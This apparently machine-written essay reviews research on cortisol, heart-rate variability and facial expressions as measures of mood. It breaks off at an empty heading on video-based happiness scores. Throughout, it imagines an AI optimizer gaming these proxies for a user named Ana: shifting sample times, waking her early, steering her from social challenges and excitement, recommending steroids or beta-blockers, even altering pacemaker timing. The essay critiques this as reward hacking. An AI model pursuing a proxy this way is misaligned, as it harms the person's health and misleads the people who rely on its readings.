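Six prompts on one day a month measure a person's happiness imprecisely, and the resulting error would weaken any real correlation. It can't have eliminated every correlation, because the same happiness ratings correlated with people's ratings of their own health at 0.57 between people and 0.19 within a person, though a cheerful mood may have raised both ratings and produced part of that correlation. The 90 percent confidence interval for the within-person correlation with cortisol ran from −0.02 to 0.11. The end most favorable to cortisol as a marker is −0.02. If that is the true correlation, an AI that chose the lowest-cortisol plan out of 1,000 for Ana's next three months would raise her happiness by only about 0.06 standard deviations in the bell-curve model described earlier.

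Lawes and Eid suggest that changes in wellbeing may affect cortisol only briefly, which would reconcile their results with the more positive saliva studies. If so, an optimizer would have to sample Ana's saliva many times a day to learn anything about her mood, which would remove the main advantage of a marker over a questionnaire.

### Lowering cortisol with drugs

The correlation could be weak even if cortisol makes people feel bad, for instance if dozens of other influences on mood mask its effect. Giving people a drug that lowers cortisol avoids this problem.

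Dexamethasone is a synthetic steroid that suppresses cortisol by binding to the same receptors. When it reaches the pituitary, the gland responds as if cortisol were already high and stops releasing ACTH, and without ACTH the adrenal glands make almost no cortisol. Andrews and colleagues gave 30 healthy men either 2 milligrams of dexamethasone or a placebo at bedtime and put them through the Trier test the next morning. In the dexamethasone group, cortisol stayed at or below the lowest level that the laboratory could detect, but felt stress still rose. According to the paper's summary, it was higher than on placebo, but the difference was only a trend in the statistical tests. Heart rate was also about ten beats a minute higher on dexamethasone, so perhaps the sympathetic nervous system was making up for the missing cortisol.

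Ali, Nitschke and Cooperman (2017) tested that possibility in *Suppressing the endocrine and autonomic stress systems does not impact the emotional stress experience*. They gave 22 men and women dexamethasone the night before the Trier test and 80 milligrams of propranolol an hour before it. Propranolol, a beta-blocker, prevents adrenaline and noradrenaline from acting on the heart and other organs. Another 24 people took placebos. In the drug group, cortisol, heart rate and a salivary enzyme influenced by the sympathetic nervous system did not rise during the test. Yet these volunteers felt as stressed as the placebo group, and their mood and self-esteem worsened just as much. With about two dozen people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference but probably not a large one.

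Dexamethasone complicates such experiments because it has its own effects on the body. Metyrapone complicates them less because it blocks a chemical step in the adrenal glands' production of cortisol. In *Controlling intrusive thoughts of future fears under stress*, Ashton, Smeets and Quaedflieg (2023) gave volunteers metyrapone, propranolol or a placebo before ten minutes of alternately holding a hand in near-freezing water and doing hard arithmetic. An experimenter criticized their answers while they watched their own faces on a screen. A fourth group took a placebo, put a hand in lukewarm water and repeatedly counted to 25. The analysis covered 164 people, about 40 in each group.

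| Group | How stressful, painful and unpleasant (0–100) | Negative feeling before (5–25) | Negative feeling after (5–25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm water, placebo | 9.2 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Stress, placebo | 64.6 | 6.1 | 9.2 |
| Stress, metyrapone | 65.9 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| Stress, propranolol | 68.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 |

The differences among the three stressed groups are small enough to be chance. But cortisol was lower in the metyrapone group than in every other group, including the people with their hands in lukewarm water. An optimizer judging by cortisol would rank the metyrapone group as the calmest, even though they had just rated their experience 66 out of 100 for unpleasantness.

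Lowering cortisol has psychological effects. Ali, Cooperman and colleagues asked people to rate how threatening faces looked in photographs the day before the Trier test and again right after it. On placebo, ratings of neutral faces rose by 0.27 points on a ten-point scale. On dexamethasone, they fell by 0.16. That fall may not be a benefit, because the judges in the Trier test also had neutral faces, and the researchers interpreted the placebo result as healthy attention to the kind of face that had just caused trouble.

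### Whether cortisol protects mood

Some psychologists suspect that lowering cortisol does harm. On their view, stress makes people feel worse and triggers the release of cortisol, which then limits how bad they feel or for how long. Cortisol would therefore accompany distress without causing it.

Cortisol could plausibly have this effect because it passes from the blood into the brain, where it binds to receptors in the prefrontal cortex and other areas that help regulate emotion. In a brain-imaging experiment that Het and colleagues cite, hydrocortisone (cortisol given as a medicine) made the amygdala, a brain region that helps detect threats, respond less to emotional faces. Cortisol may also change what people pay attention to.

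The most persuasive evidence comes from experiments that raised cortisol. Het and Oliver Wolf found that people given cortisol before a stressful task felt less bad afterwards than people given a placebo. In another trial, patients with phobias reported less anxiety if they took cortisol an hour before facing what they feared. Cortisol hardly affects the mood of people at rest, so it seems to affect mood only when something upsetting happens. An optimizer rewarded for low cortisol would withhold this treatment from patients with phobias.

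Het and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the cortisol that people produce naturally. They combined five of their own experiments, with 232 participants, about half of whom took the Trier test. Among those who took it, people who felt worse afterward tended to have less cortisol. In *Inverse association between stress induced cortisol elevations and negative emotional reactivity*, Abercrombie, Barnes and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in 68 adults.

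Het and colleagues' result is fragile. It appeared in a statistical model that adjusted for time, sex, age and other factors, but the simple correlation was −0.06 and could easily have been due to chance. Participants also rated their mood immediately after the test, about ten minutes before cortisol peaked, so the peak can't have caused the ratings. People who habitually reinterpret or suppress their emotions have larger cortisol responses to stress, so their way of handling emotion might produce both the extra cortisol and the better mood.

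*Opioid-blunted cortisol response to stress is associated with increased negative mood* (Massaccesi, Willeit and colleagues, 2022) reports unexpected evidence that the cortisol response protects mood under stress. The team gave 80 healthy women 10 milligrams of morphine or a placebo before the Trier test, in which the women had to count backward from 2,043 in steps of 17. The researchers expected morphine to ease the stress. It prevented the usual rise in cortisol, but the women on morphine were angrier after the test than those on placebo. Their general negative mood was also higher, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and sadness and positive mood didn't differ.

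Morphine does many things besides lowering cortisol, so the anger may have another cause. In two earlier trials, other opioids also lowered cortisol, and participants found the test less threatening or less challenging, though their mood was no better. But two findings fit the idea that cortisol was helping. Morphine left heart rate unchanged, and in the placebo group, the women whose cortisol rose more reported smaller increases in anger and negative mood (correlations of about −0.37).

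Sex may explain some of the disagreement between experiments. Ali, Nitschke and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic manipulations of the biological stress systems result in sex-specific compensatory stress responses*, suppressed either cortisol or the sympathetic nervous system before the Trier test. In men, the other system responded more strongly, and mood did not worsen significantly. In women, mood worsened whichever system the researchers suppressed. Ashton and colleagues found no such harm from metyrapone in a mostly female sample, but all the women in it were taking hormonal contraceptives, which change how cortisol responds to stress.

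The hypothesis that cortisol protects mood under stress remains reasonable, though its support is mixed. More important for an optimizer, none of these experiments found that lowering cortisol with a drug improved people's mood under stress.

### Feeling calmer while cortisol stays high

In *β-Adrenergic Contributions to Emotion and Physiology During an Acute Psychosocial Stressor*, MacCormack, Armstrong-Carter and colleagues (2021) found evidence that one of the body's stress responses, β-adrenergic activity, influences feeling. If no stress response did, every bodily marker of stress would be a doubtful sign of mood. They gave 43 young adults 40 milligrams of propranolol and another 47 a placebo, then put them all through the Trier test. Participants rated 40 emotions, from bored to excited, on a scale from 1 to 5.

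Tense negative emotions such as anxiety and anger rose by an average of 0.75 points in people on placebo and about 0.53 points in people on propranolol, or roughly 30 percent less. The drug had no effect on other kinds of emotion, or on any emotion while people were resting. It also didn't change people's judgment that the test was difficult, stressful and unpleasant.

Cortisol started somewhat higher in the propranolol group than in the placebo group and rose by the same amount. A system that judged stress by cortisol would therefore have rated the propranolol group as more stressed, even though they felt calmer. It would have rejected the only drug in these experiments that seemed to make the Trier test easier to bear.

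It is uncertain whether propranolol reliably reduces felt stress. Ashton and colleagues found no relief from the same dose, and Ali, Nitschke and Cooperman found none from a larger dose combined with dexamethasone. *The Combined Propranolol/TSST Paradigm*, an earlier experiment with the Trier test, also found that the drug did not reduce felt stress. MacCormack and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments had fewer than 20 people on the drug and asked about only one or two feelings, which makes a modest effect easy to miss. This criticism is fair for the older work but applies less to Ashton and colleagues, who had 40 people on propranolol, though they did ask about far fewer emotions. Most likely, propranolol eases tension slightly for some people and does little for other bad feelings.

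### Longer treatment and disease

The effects of lowering cortisol for an hour in a laboratory may differ from those of lowering it for months. Doctors have a reason to try the longer treatment, because many people with severe depression have persistently high cortisol. The *Study protocol for the randomised controlled trial* of metyrapone known as ADD gives a more specific reason. In animals, steroids like cortisol make common antidepressants less able to raise serotonin, and drugs that oppose these steroids have the reverse effect.

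The ADD trial enrolled 165 people in Britain whose depression had not responded to at least two antidepressants. They took 500 milligrams of metyrapone or a placebo twice a day for three weeks, on top of their usual medication. Two weeks after treatment ended, the metyrapone group's depression had improved no more than the placebo group's, according to the review *Augmentative Pharmacological Strategies in Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*. An earlier, smaller trial with hospital patients had been broadly positive.

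Metyrapone failed to keep cortisol down, so the trial doesn't prove that lowering cortisol is useless against depression. *The Role of Inflammatory Proteins in Anti-Glucocorticoid Therapy for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (Strawbridge, Jamieson and colleagues, 2021) reports that ACTH had risen markedly by the end of the three weeks, probably because the pituitary was compensating for the blocked step in the adrenal glands. The paper analyzed 129 of the patients and found that more than a third of those assigned to metyrapone had not taken it as instructed. Among those who had, levels of the inflammatory protein interleukin-6 rose, and patients with larger increases tended to be more depressed afterwards. The trial also did not select people with high cortisol, who would have had the most to gain.

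An optimizer that kept measuring Ana's cortisol would run into the same resistance. A doctor might then stop using metyrapone, but a system rewarded only for the cortisol reading would have reason to raise the dose.

In Cushing's syndrome, cortisol stays very high for years, often because a small pituitary tumor keeps releasing ACTH. Many patients become depressed or irritable. Removing the tumor lowers their cortisol and usually improves their mood, so for these people cortisol is a sensible target. But many still feel tired and report a poorer quality of life years after their cortisol returns to normal.

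People with adrenal insufficiency make too little cortisol, and before treatment they are often exhausted, weak and low in mood. They need replacement steroids every day, and without them an infection or injury can be fatal. An AI designed to make cortisol as low as possible would push everyone toward this disease.

Synthetic steroids can lower a patient's measured cortisol while making the patient worse. The dexamethasone that reduced cortisol to undetectable levels in Andrews and colleagues' volunteers also activated steroid receptors in most of the body, so their tissues responded as if cortisol were very high. Only the brain was left short of steroid, because dexamethasone at that dose hardly enters it. One tablet did the volunteers no lasting harm. But doctors prescribe dexamethasone and related drugs such as prednisone for months at a time, for conditions from asthma to arthritis, and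 high doses can cause insomnia, irritability, depression and sometimes mania. Long use can even cause Cushing's syndrome in a patient whose adrenal glands have almost stopped making cortisol. Because steroids distort cortisol measurements, both Stafford and colleagues and Lawes and Eid excluded people who were taking them. An AI optimizing for low cortisol would have a strong reason to prescribe them.

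### Lower readings without drugs

An AI that couldn't prescribe anything could still keep Ana's cortisol down by keeping her away from whatever raises it. She would not apply for the better job, because strangers would judge her at the interview. She would skip the wedding toast, the driving test and most first dates. Each refusal would spare her a short unpleasant experience, and the AI would be rewarded for her lower cortisol. Her life might become smaller and lonelier with little effect on her cortisol. If she was already anxious about being judged, avoiding it would probably make the anxiety worse, since people mostly get over such fears by facing them.

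An AI could also lower Ana's cortisol in a healthier way, by helping her practice interviews until they bothered her less. People who take the Trier test repeatedly tend to produce less cortisol as they get used to it. But Ana's cortisol would rise during the first few attempts, while declining the interview lowers it today. The AI will favor avoidance unless its designers reward it for results months ahead and it can predict those results.

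The easiest way to lower Ana's reading is to change when she gives the sample. Moving it from breakfast to bedtime would cut the reading by almost 90 percent on a typical day. Even a delay within the morning would lower it substantially without improving her life. In the largest of Stafford and colleagues' studies, cortisol fell by about 13 nanomoles per liter, from about 21, in the three hours after the early sample.

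Designers could fix the time of day for sampling, as researchers do. The AI might then wake Ana at five so that her morning peak would be well past by the time of her nine o'clock sample. She would have a low cortisol reading despite being short of sleep. Hair samples would prevent this because they add up three months of cortisol, but things other than mood can affect them too. Lawes and Eid asked their participants about hair color and how often they washed their hair, because both may affect how much cortisol the laboratory finds. An AI rewarded for low hair cortisol might therefore learn to recommend more frequent hair washing.

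## Heart-rate variability

About 455 million people used a smartwatch in 2024, according to Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?*. Many of these watches time the wearer's heartbeats and calculate a stress score from the variation in the time between them. An optimizer could read that score every few minutes, whereas nobody can wear a cortisol test all day, so the score is perhaps the most convenient target of all the mood markers.

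### How the heartbeat varies

Heart-rate variability (HRV) is the variation in time between successive heartbeats. A heart that beats 60 times a minute does not beat exactly once a second. One gap may last 0.95 seconds and the next 1.04. The most common way to express this over a few minutes is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences:

RMSSD = √(average of the squared differences between each interval and the next)

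Suppose a chest strap records four intervals between heartbeats of 800, 850, 790 and 860 milliseconds. The differences between neighboring intervals are +50, −60 and +70. Their squares are 2,500, 3,600 and 4,900, which average 3,667. The square root of that average is the RMSSD, about 60.6 milliseconds. If the same intervals had run from shortest to longest, the differences would have been 10, 50 and 10, and the RMSSD would have been 30 milliseconds. The average heart rate is about 73 beats a minute in both cases. RMSSD therefore reflects changes from one beat to the next and is little affected by slow drifts.

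Most of these quick changes come from the vagus nerve, which runs from the brainstem to the heart and other organs. The heart has its own pacemaker, a patch of tissue called the sinoatrial node, which would fire about 100 times a minute on its own. The vagus slows it by releasing acetylcholine. *Positive affect and heart rate variability* (Beatton, Chan and colleagues, 2024) explains that this effect peaks in less than five seconds, whereas the sympathetic nerves, which speed the heart up, take longer. Only the vagus acts fast enough to make one interval much longer than the one before it.

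The heart speeds up as a person inhales and slows down as they exhale, because the vagus nerve slows it less during inhalation and more during exhalation. Some researchers measure this rhythm as high-frequency HRV, which covers cycles of roughly 2.5 to 7 seconds, the usual length of a breath. It tends to rise and fall with RMSSD. Low-frequency HRV covers cycles of about 7 to 25 seconds. Many studies treat the ratio of low- to high-frequency HRV as a measure of stress, but physiologists dispute what it means.

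### HRV, vagal activity, calm and stress scores

An inference from a watch's stress score to calm can fail at any of three steps: from the score to HRV, from HRV to vagal activity, or from vagal activity to calm.

RMSSD measures vagal activity imperfectly because it reflects how much the nerve's influence fluctuates, not its average strength. Deep, slow breaths increase the fluctuation even if the average stays the same. RMSSD can also be high for reasons unrelated to the vagus. In atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, the heart beats irregularly and RMSSD can be very high, though the patient may feel breathless and frightened.

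Vagal activity can be high without a feeling of calm, as in deep sleep, when people feel little or nothing. It is also a weak indicator of valence, since someone lying on a sofa may be contented or in despair.

The Garmin watches in the largest studies use heart rate, HRV and movement to calculate a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes. The company that designed the formula has not published enough detail for anyone to reproduce it. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, plotted a million of these scores and found that an unusually large number were exactly 25, the highest value that the watch still labels as rest. They suspect that the company wants to avoid telling customers too often that they are stressed. If an AI optimized for this score, a software update that changed the formula could make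 users appear happier even if their mood stayed the same.

### Stress scores in daily life

Siepe and colleagues' main aim was to compare watch readings with self-reports. They gave students in the Netherlands a Garmin watch to wear for 85 days and sent four short surveys a day to their phones. The largest analysis included 781 students, and the one on stress included 730. The researchers averaged the watch's readings over the half hour around each survey, then checked whether a student's readings were higher than usual when their ratings were also higher than usual.

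| Watch reading | Student's rating, 1 to 7 | Standardized within-person association |
|---|---|---|
| Stress score | "I feel stressed right now" | 0.026 |
| "Body battery", an estimate of energy | "I feel tired right now" | −0.082 |
| Hours of sleep | "Last night, I slept well" | 0.26 |

The watch's sleep data matched students' own ratings fairly well. When a student rated their sleep one point better, the watch had typically recorded about 20 more minutes of it. The stress score barely tracked reported stress. A student who went from the bottom of the stress scale to the top would, on average, have a score about 3 points higher out of 100. The score rose by almost 19 points between the morning survey and the midday one, so, as with cortisol, the easiest way to get a lower reading is to take it at a different time.

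The researchers tried 15 time windows, which ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and fell before, around or after the survey. The association was tiny in all of them. Error in the stress ratings probably weakened it. The students rated stress with a single question, and most reported little stress most of the time, partly because the study excluded people with moderate or severe depression. But the sleep ratings also came from a single question, and their association with the watch's measurements was ten times as strong.

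The relationship also varies widely between students. On average, the watch's score rose 0.49 points for each one-point rise in felt stress, but the standard deviation of this slope across students was 1.29. If the slopes follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, about 35 percent of students have a negative slope, meaning their watches tend to show less stress when they feel more.

Suppose Ana is one of them. An optimizer that has learned the average pattern will try to lower her score, and when it succeeds, it will tend to choose moments and activities in which she feels slightly worse. The effect would be small. The standardized association is about −0.04 for a student one standard deviation below the average and only about 0.10 for a student one standard deviation above it, so for nearly everyone in the study, the score is only weakly related to mood.

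The optimizer could try to learn Ana's own pattern, but reliably detecting a correlation of 0.10 takes roughly 800 paired readings. Ana would have to report her stress four times a day for more than six months. By then, those reports would give the optimizer a detailed record of how she feels, so it would have little need for the data from her watch.

Siepe and colleagues studied one company's score, so perhaps its formula is flawed and HRV itself does better. In *Alignment Between Heart Rate Variability From Fitness Trackers and Perceived Stress*, Martinez, Grover and colleagues (2022) calculated HRV directly from the intervals between heartbeats that Garmin watches recorded. The 657 office workers in the study rated their stress once a day for eight weeks, 14,695 times in all. Across the time windows the researchers tried, several HRV measures together explained an average of 1 percent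 of the variation in felt stress. The best window, from 8 in the morning to 6 in the evening, explained 2.2 percent.

People's ratings of their anxiety and of their positive and negative feelings explained 54.7 percent, and adding HRV raised the figure to 54.8. A year later, the team asked 327 of the same people when the most stressful part of their day had been, in case the daily survey had missed it. HRV during those hours was a slightly worse predictor of how stressful they were than HRV over the whole working day.

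Martinez and colleagues also found that HRV mostly didn't distinguish stress from other strong feelings. The three HRV measures that predicted stress most clearly were associated with positive feeling in the same direction, so a plan that shifted them toward less stress would also shift them toward less pleasure. The likely reason is that fear and excitement both speed up the heart, as Eiko Fried of the Dutch study notes in Leiden University's account of it.

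HRV performs better in laboratories, where people sit still and the stress begins at a set time. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues, 2025), 60 people did restful and stressful tasks, and Garmin's stress score differed between the two. But the score was only marginally useful for predicting how stressed a person felt, and heart rate alone was better.

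Some studies of daily life have also found the expected link. *Daily Stress and Heart Rate Variability Among Mindfulness Meditation Practitioners*, which covers about 4,500 survey responses, found that RMSSD was lower when people reported moderate or high stress. Participants were also more stressed during work and housework than at rest, so physical activity may explain some of the difference in RMSSD.

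Daytime movement adds so much noise that many researchers prefer to measure HRV at night or just after waking. *Resting Heart Rate Variability Measured by Consumer Wearables* (Hernandez, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed five such studies, one of which drew on the same office workers as Martinez and colleagues. A person's general stress or low mood on one day did not significantly predict a lower RMSSD that night or the next morning in any of the five. Among the office workers, feeling better than usual was associated with a very slightly lower RMSSD the following night.

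Of the factors measured the day before, alcohol had the strongest link to morning HRV. In a group of 25 student interns, the correlation between drinking and the next morning's RMSSD was −0.32, compared with −0.09 for mental exhaustion. An AI that maximized morning HRV would soon learn to persuade people not to drink. That would be good for some of them, but it has little to do with whether they enjoyed themselves.

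Comparisons between people looked more promising. Among 108 adults with diabetes, those with higher RMSSD tended to have fewer symptoms of depression (a correlation of −0.22) and less distress about their illness (−0.30). Resting HRV may help doctors notice patients who are unwell, though both correlations are only between people.

### Excitement and lower HRV

Most of the studies concern stress, but a person can be free of stress without being happy. *Associations Between Positive Affect and Heart Rate Variability* (Schneider, Rominger and Schwerdtfeger, 2025) reviews 36 studies of pleasant feelings, with 5,501 participants in total. In the studies that found a relation, more positive affect usually went with higher HRV. But a third found no relation, and the methods differed too much for the reviewers to calculate an average effect.

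Separating calm pleasure from excited pleasure clears up part of the confusion. In one of the reviewed studies, 117 adults reported their feelings during everyday life while a device recorded their heartbeats. RMSSD was higher than usual when they felt relaxed and lower than usual when they felt energetic and enthusiastic. A study of 161 patients with a heritable heart condition found the same pattern in high-frequency HRV.

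Hachenberger, Li and colleagues (*Heart Rate Variability's Association with Positive and Negative Affect in Daily Life*, 2023) found the same pattern for excitement in a small sample of 26 young adults, mostly women, who wore chest sensors for a week. When participants were upright and still, their RMSSD was lower in the five minutes before they reported feeling enthusiastic, one of the best feelings in the questionnaire. RMSSD had no detectable relation to feeling sad, upset or worried, which were among the worst.

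A system that tried to raise RMSSD minute by minute would therefore have reason to discourage excitement. If Ana's team were about to win a final, her HRV would probably be low, and the system could raise it by suggesting that she turn off the television. It would also recommend a bath over dancing. Some people would be content with such a life, but many would be bored, and their boredom might not show up in the reading.

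The study of 117 adults also found a reversal like the one in the invented messaging example. People who felt enthusiastic more often than others had higher RMSSD on average, even though each person's RMSSD fell in enthusiastic moments. Hachenberger and colleagues suggest that physical fitness could produce the reversal, because fit people may have both better moods and higher HRV.

Not all studies find lower RMSSD in good moments. Beatton and colleagues asked more than 300 Austrians to log their activities and mood for 24 hours, and people felt somewhat better during activities in which their RMSSD was higher. Participants rated each activity on a single scale from bad to good, which combines calm and excited pleasure. Schneider and colleagues say that differences in how studies handle posture could also explain some of the disagreement. In *Resting vagally-mediated heart rate variability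 in the laboratory*, Bylsma, DeMarree and colleagues (2024) measured 303 adults at rest and then surveyed them six times a day for a week. Those with higher HRV reported no more positive affect than the others, but they less often responded to bad feelings by distracting themselves or brooding. This suggests that resting HRV may reflect how people handle emotions more than how pleasant their lives are.

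The relation between HRV and pleasant feeling may not be linear. Four of the reviewed studies looked for a curve. One, of 91 women, found an inverted U, in which HRV was highest at moderate levels of positive affect and lower at both extremes. Another, of 305 students, found an inverted U in women but a linear relation in men. The other two found no curve, including by far the largest of the four, a study of 967 women. If the curve is real, a system that maximized HRV would have reason to keep women moderately cheerful rather than very happy. However, all four studies compared different people, not the same person at different times.

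### Breathing, posture and fitness

HRV has several causes besides mood that are much easier to change, and breathing is the easiest. At about six breaths a minute, breathing matches the rhythm of the baroreflex, by which pressure sensors in the arteries slow the heart when blood pressure rises. The two rhythms reinforce each other, so the heart rate rises and falls much further with every breath. *Effects of a brief resonance frequency breathing intervention on heart rate variability* reports that this happens at between 4.5 and 7 breaths a minute, depending on the person.

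In *Singing at 0.1 Hz as a Resonance Frequency Intervention*, Tanzmeister, Rominger and colleagues (2022) inadvertently ran a good test of whether mood improves when HRV rises. They divided 101 people into four groups. One breathed at six breaths a minute, another sang at the same pace, a third breathed freely, and the fourth sang freely. Low-frequency HRV, which covers rhythms this slow, rose in both paced groups, while positive affect rose in both singing groups. An optimizer judging by low-frequency HRV would have chosen slow breathing over free singing, although of those two groups, only the free singers' mood improved.

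Posture also has a large effect. In Hachenberger and colleagues' recordings, RMSSD averaged 43.5 milliseconds when people were lying down, 32.4 when they were upright and 17.6 when they were walking, cycling or jogging. Ana would therefore score highest on an afternoon spent in bed. Researchers avoid this problem by comparing only readings from the same posture, and an optimizer's designers could do the same. But the optimizer could still raise Ana's RMSSD by keeping her sitting still, or by talking to her in a slow rhythm that her breathing followed.

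Fitness is a more benign outside cause. Endurance training usually raises resting HRV over weeks or months, and regular exercise also improves many people's mood, so a system that pursued HRV this way might do some good. But a workout lowers HRV while it lasts, and a hard one can keep it low into the next day, so athletes use morning readings to check whether they trained too hard the day before. A system that maximized HRV over the next day would therefore advise Ana against running, much as it would advise her against practicing interviews. One that maximized it over several months might help her become a good cyclist without detecting that she was lonely.

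### Drugs and transplanted hearts

Drugs can raise HRV while doing nothing for mood, and they can improve mood while HRV falls.

An AI rewarded for raising RMSSD would have reason to recommend beta-blockers to almost everyone. These drugs, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure and several heart conditions, usually raise RMSSD because they slow the heart, and longer intervals between beats leave more room for variation. In the experiments with the Trier test, however, the beta-blocker propranolol had at best a modest and inconsistent effect on felt stress. Beta-blockers can also cause fatigue and cold hands, and they are dangerous for some people with asthma.

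Anticholinergic drugs can raise or lower HRV depending on the dose. They block acetylcholine, which the vagus nerve releases to slow the heart. A large dose of atropine, for example, makes the heart race and almost eliminates HRV. A low dose can slow the heart a little and raise HRV, apparently because it makes the vagus more active but is too small to block the nerve's effect on the heart. Scopolamine, which travelers wear as a skin patch to prevent motion sickness rather than to improve their mood, can raise HRV in this way. It can also cause dry mouth, drowsiness, blurred vision and, sometimes in older people, confusion. Researchers have tried scopolamine infusions as a treatment for depression, with mixed results.

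Some antidepressants lower HRV, most clearly tricyclics such as amitriptyline, an older group of drugs that block acetylcholine as a side effect. Many patients feel much better on tricyclics even though their hearts beat faster and more evenly. Newer antidepressants such as sertraline affect HRV less. A tricyclic's effect on the heart can be a reasonable medical concern, but an optimizer that treated HRV as a sign of mood would mistake the drop for worsening mood and try to take the patient off the drug.

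Mood can also improve without a change in HRV. *Resting State Heart Rate Variability in Depression*, a review, describes 50 hospital patients who received intensive psychotherapy for about nine weeks. Their depression eased, but their HRV stayed about the same. Two-thirds were taking antidepressants, which may have obscured a change. An older study in the same review excluded anyone on tricyclics or beta-blockers. It gave 30 depressed heart patients up to 16 sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy, and daytime RMSSD rose among the more severely depressed. So recovery from depression sometimes raises HRV, but a therapist paid for raising HRV might have earned nothing from the nine-week treatment, even though the patients' depression eased.

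Heart transplants provide the clearest test of heart-rate variability as a sign of mood. The surgeon has to cut the nerves to the old heart, so the new one beats without any connection to the recipient's vagus nerve. It typically runs at 90 to 110 beats a minute at rest, with very little variation. Breathing still stretches the heart slightly, and adrenaline in the blood can still speed it up, but both effects are small or slow. Some nerves grow back over the years, usually only in part. Recipients still feel joy, dread and boredom like anyone else. If a man watched his daughter's wedding a year after the operation, having not expected to live to see it, his RMSSD would be about as low as on the worst day of his illness.

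The transplant case shows that HRV is neither part of feeling good nor necessary for it. HRV depends on a connection between brain and heart that surgery, drugs and disease can alter without changing how a person feels. It can still be a good measurement for people with intact nerves, and a sensible company would tell transplant patients to ignore the stress score. But an optimizer with access to that connection could raise HRV without improving mood. For instance, a system that could reprogram a patient's electronic pacemaker might vary the timing of its pulses to produce any desired RMSSD.

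### Whether biofeedback works by raising HRV

The best argument for HRV as a target is that people who practice raising it often report feeling better. In HRV biofeedback, a person watches their heart rate on a screen and learns to breathe at the pace that makes it rise and fall the most. Training usually consists of 10- to 30-minute sessions over several weeks.

One meta-analysis found that people trained in heart-rate variability biofeedback reported much less stress and anxiety. *Effects of a brief resonance frequency breathing intervention* gives the effect as 0.81 standard deviations from before training to after, and 0.83 compared with control groups. An effect of 0.83 would leave the average trained person less stressed than about 80 percent of the controls, which would be impressive for any psychological treatment. Later estimates are lower. *Efficacy and Methodology of Remote Heart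 Rate Variability Biofeedback Interventions* reports that other meta-analyses found a medium effect on depression and small to medium effects on a range of problems, including anxiety and anger.

In at least one trial, HRV and mood improved together. *Bio-behavioral Interventions for Cardiovascular Diseases Rehabilitation* describes a trial of 46 patients with coronary artery disease, half of whom had five 90-minute sessions of biofeedback. High-frequency HRV rose in the treated patients, and their stress and depression fell. In another trial in the review, of 44 patients recovering from a heart attack or bypass surgery, eight weeks of practice did not change overall HRV.

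How to interpret these results depends largely on what the control group did. Stress often falls by itself, since people tend to join such studies when they feel bad, and those who only wait for treatment don't get a teacher's attention or a reason to expect improvement. Panayotova and Velikova (2026), in *Physiological adaptation during heart rate variability biofeedback in young adults*, followed 47 students for about three months. Stress, anxiety and depression fell by 1.3 to 1.9 standard deviations in those who did biofeedback, but the difference between them and the other students had narrowed by the end. *Breathwork for Chronic Stress and Mental Health*, a review of breathing techniques, also notes that few studies have used a well-designed placebo.

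In *Effect of coherent breathing on mental health and wellbeing*, Fincham, Strauss and Cavanagh (2023) had 400 British adults follow a breathing recording for about ten minutes a day over four weeks. Half breathed at 5.5 breaths a minute. The other half, the placebo group, breathed at 12, which is within the normal resting range. The same instructor made both recordings, with the same instructions and background sound. Participants found the two equally credible, and nobody who answered a question about the study's purpose guessed it.

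Average stress, on a scale from 0 to 42, fell from 15.7 to 12.7 in the slow group and from 15.6 to 12.6 in the other. Anxiety, depression and wellbeing also improved about equally in both groups. The result was the same among people who started with high stress.

If breathing exercises worked by greatly raising HRV, the slow group should have done better. Perhaps both groups benefited from sitting quietly and paying attention to their breath, or most participants would have improved anyway. HRV could still play a role, though. Fincham and colleagues did not measure it, and breathing at 12 a minute may raise vagal activity a little in people who usually breathe faster. Participants also did not see their heart rate or learn their own best breathing pace, as they would in biofeedback. They reported completing about 20 of the 28 sessions, which may have been too few.

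Some researchers have tested whether the benefit comes from HRV itself. In a trial of compassion training with 93 adults, Schneider and colleagues found that people who learned to treat themselves more kindly felt calmer and more relaxed. Increases in RMSSD statistically accounted for part of this improvement. But the training itself may have made people calm, and calm people tend to have higher RMSSD, so the result would be the same if HRV were only a by-product. A more convincing test would raise HRV without any training. Beta-blockers come close to doing that, and they don't improve mood much.

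Biofeedback probably helps some people, and a therapist or an app can offer it without knowing why it works. The explanation matters more when an AI is optimizing HRV. If the benefit comes from ten quiet minutes and a sense of control, an app that suggests slow breathing and asks afterwards whether it helped may do some good. But a system rewarded for high HRV has no reason to stop after ten minutes. It would prompt Ana to breathe six times a minute through meetings, dinner and phone calls with friends, because her HRV would stay high for as long as she kept it up.

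## Facial expressions

Smiles are easy to fake, since almost anyone can smile on request, whereas nobody can lower their cortisol just by deciding to. But a smile usually suggests something pleasant, while a racing heart can mean joy or terror. Cameras can also record smiles from across a room, without a watch or a saliva sample. StudyFinds' *AI Facial Tracking Could Help Spot Troubled Marriages, Study Finds* (2026) describes how researchers used AI to track 20 movements in the faces of 27 married couples, to find out whether spouses whose expressions move in step have better marriages.

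### How coders describe a smile

Psychologists usually describe facial expressions with the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks expressions into numbered action units, each a visible movement produced by one muscle or a small group of muscles. Unit 4, for example, is the lowering of the eyebrows. Trained coders watch a video, often frame by frame, note which units occur, and grade the strength of each from A (a trace) to E (the maximum).

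A smile is unit 12, the lip corner puller. A muscle that runs from the cheekbone to the mouth draws the corners of the lips up and outward. Unit 6, the cheek raiser, often accompanies it. In unit 6, the muscle around the eye lifts the cheeks, narrows the eyes and may wrinkle the skin at their outer corners. A smile with both units is called a Duchenne smile, after the French neurologist Guillaume Duchenne, who believed that people can move their mouths at will but that only real joy moves the muscle around the eye. A coder would record a broad smile with slightly raised cheeks as 6B+12D.

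FACS codes describe only movement. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* that the codes don't specify whether a movement expresses an emotion. Coders need many weeks of training, and experts then agree fairly well on individual units, with a reliability of nearly 0.80 out of a possible 1.

### How software turns video into a happiness score

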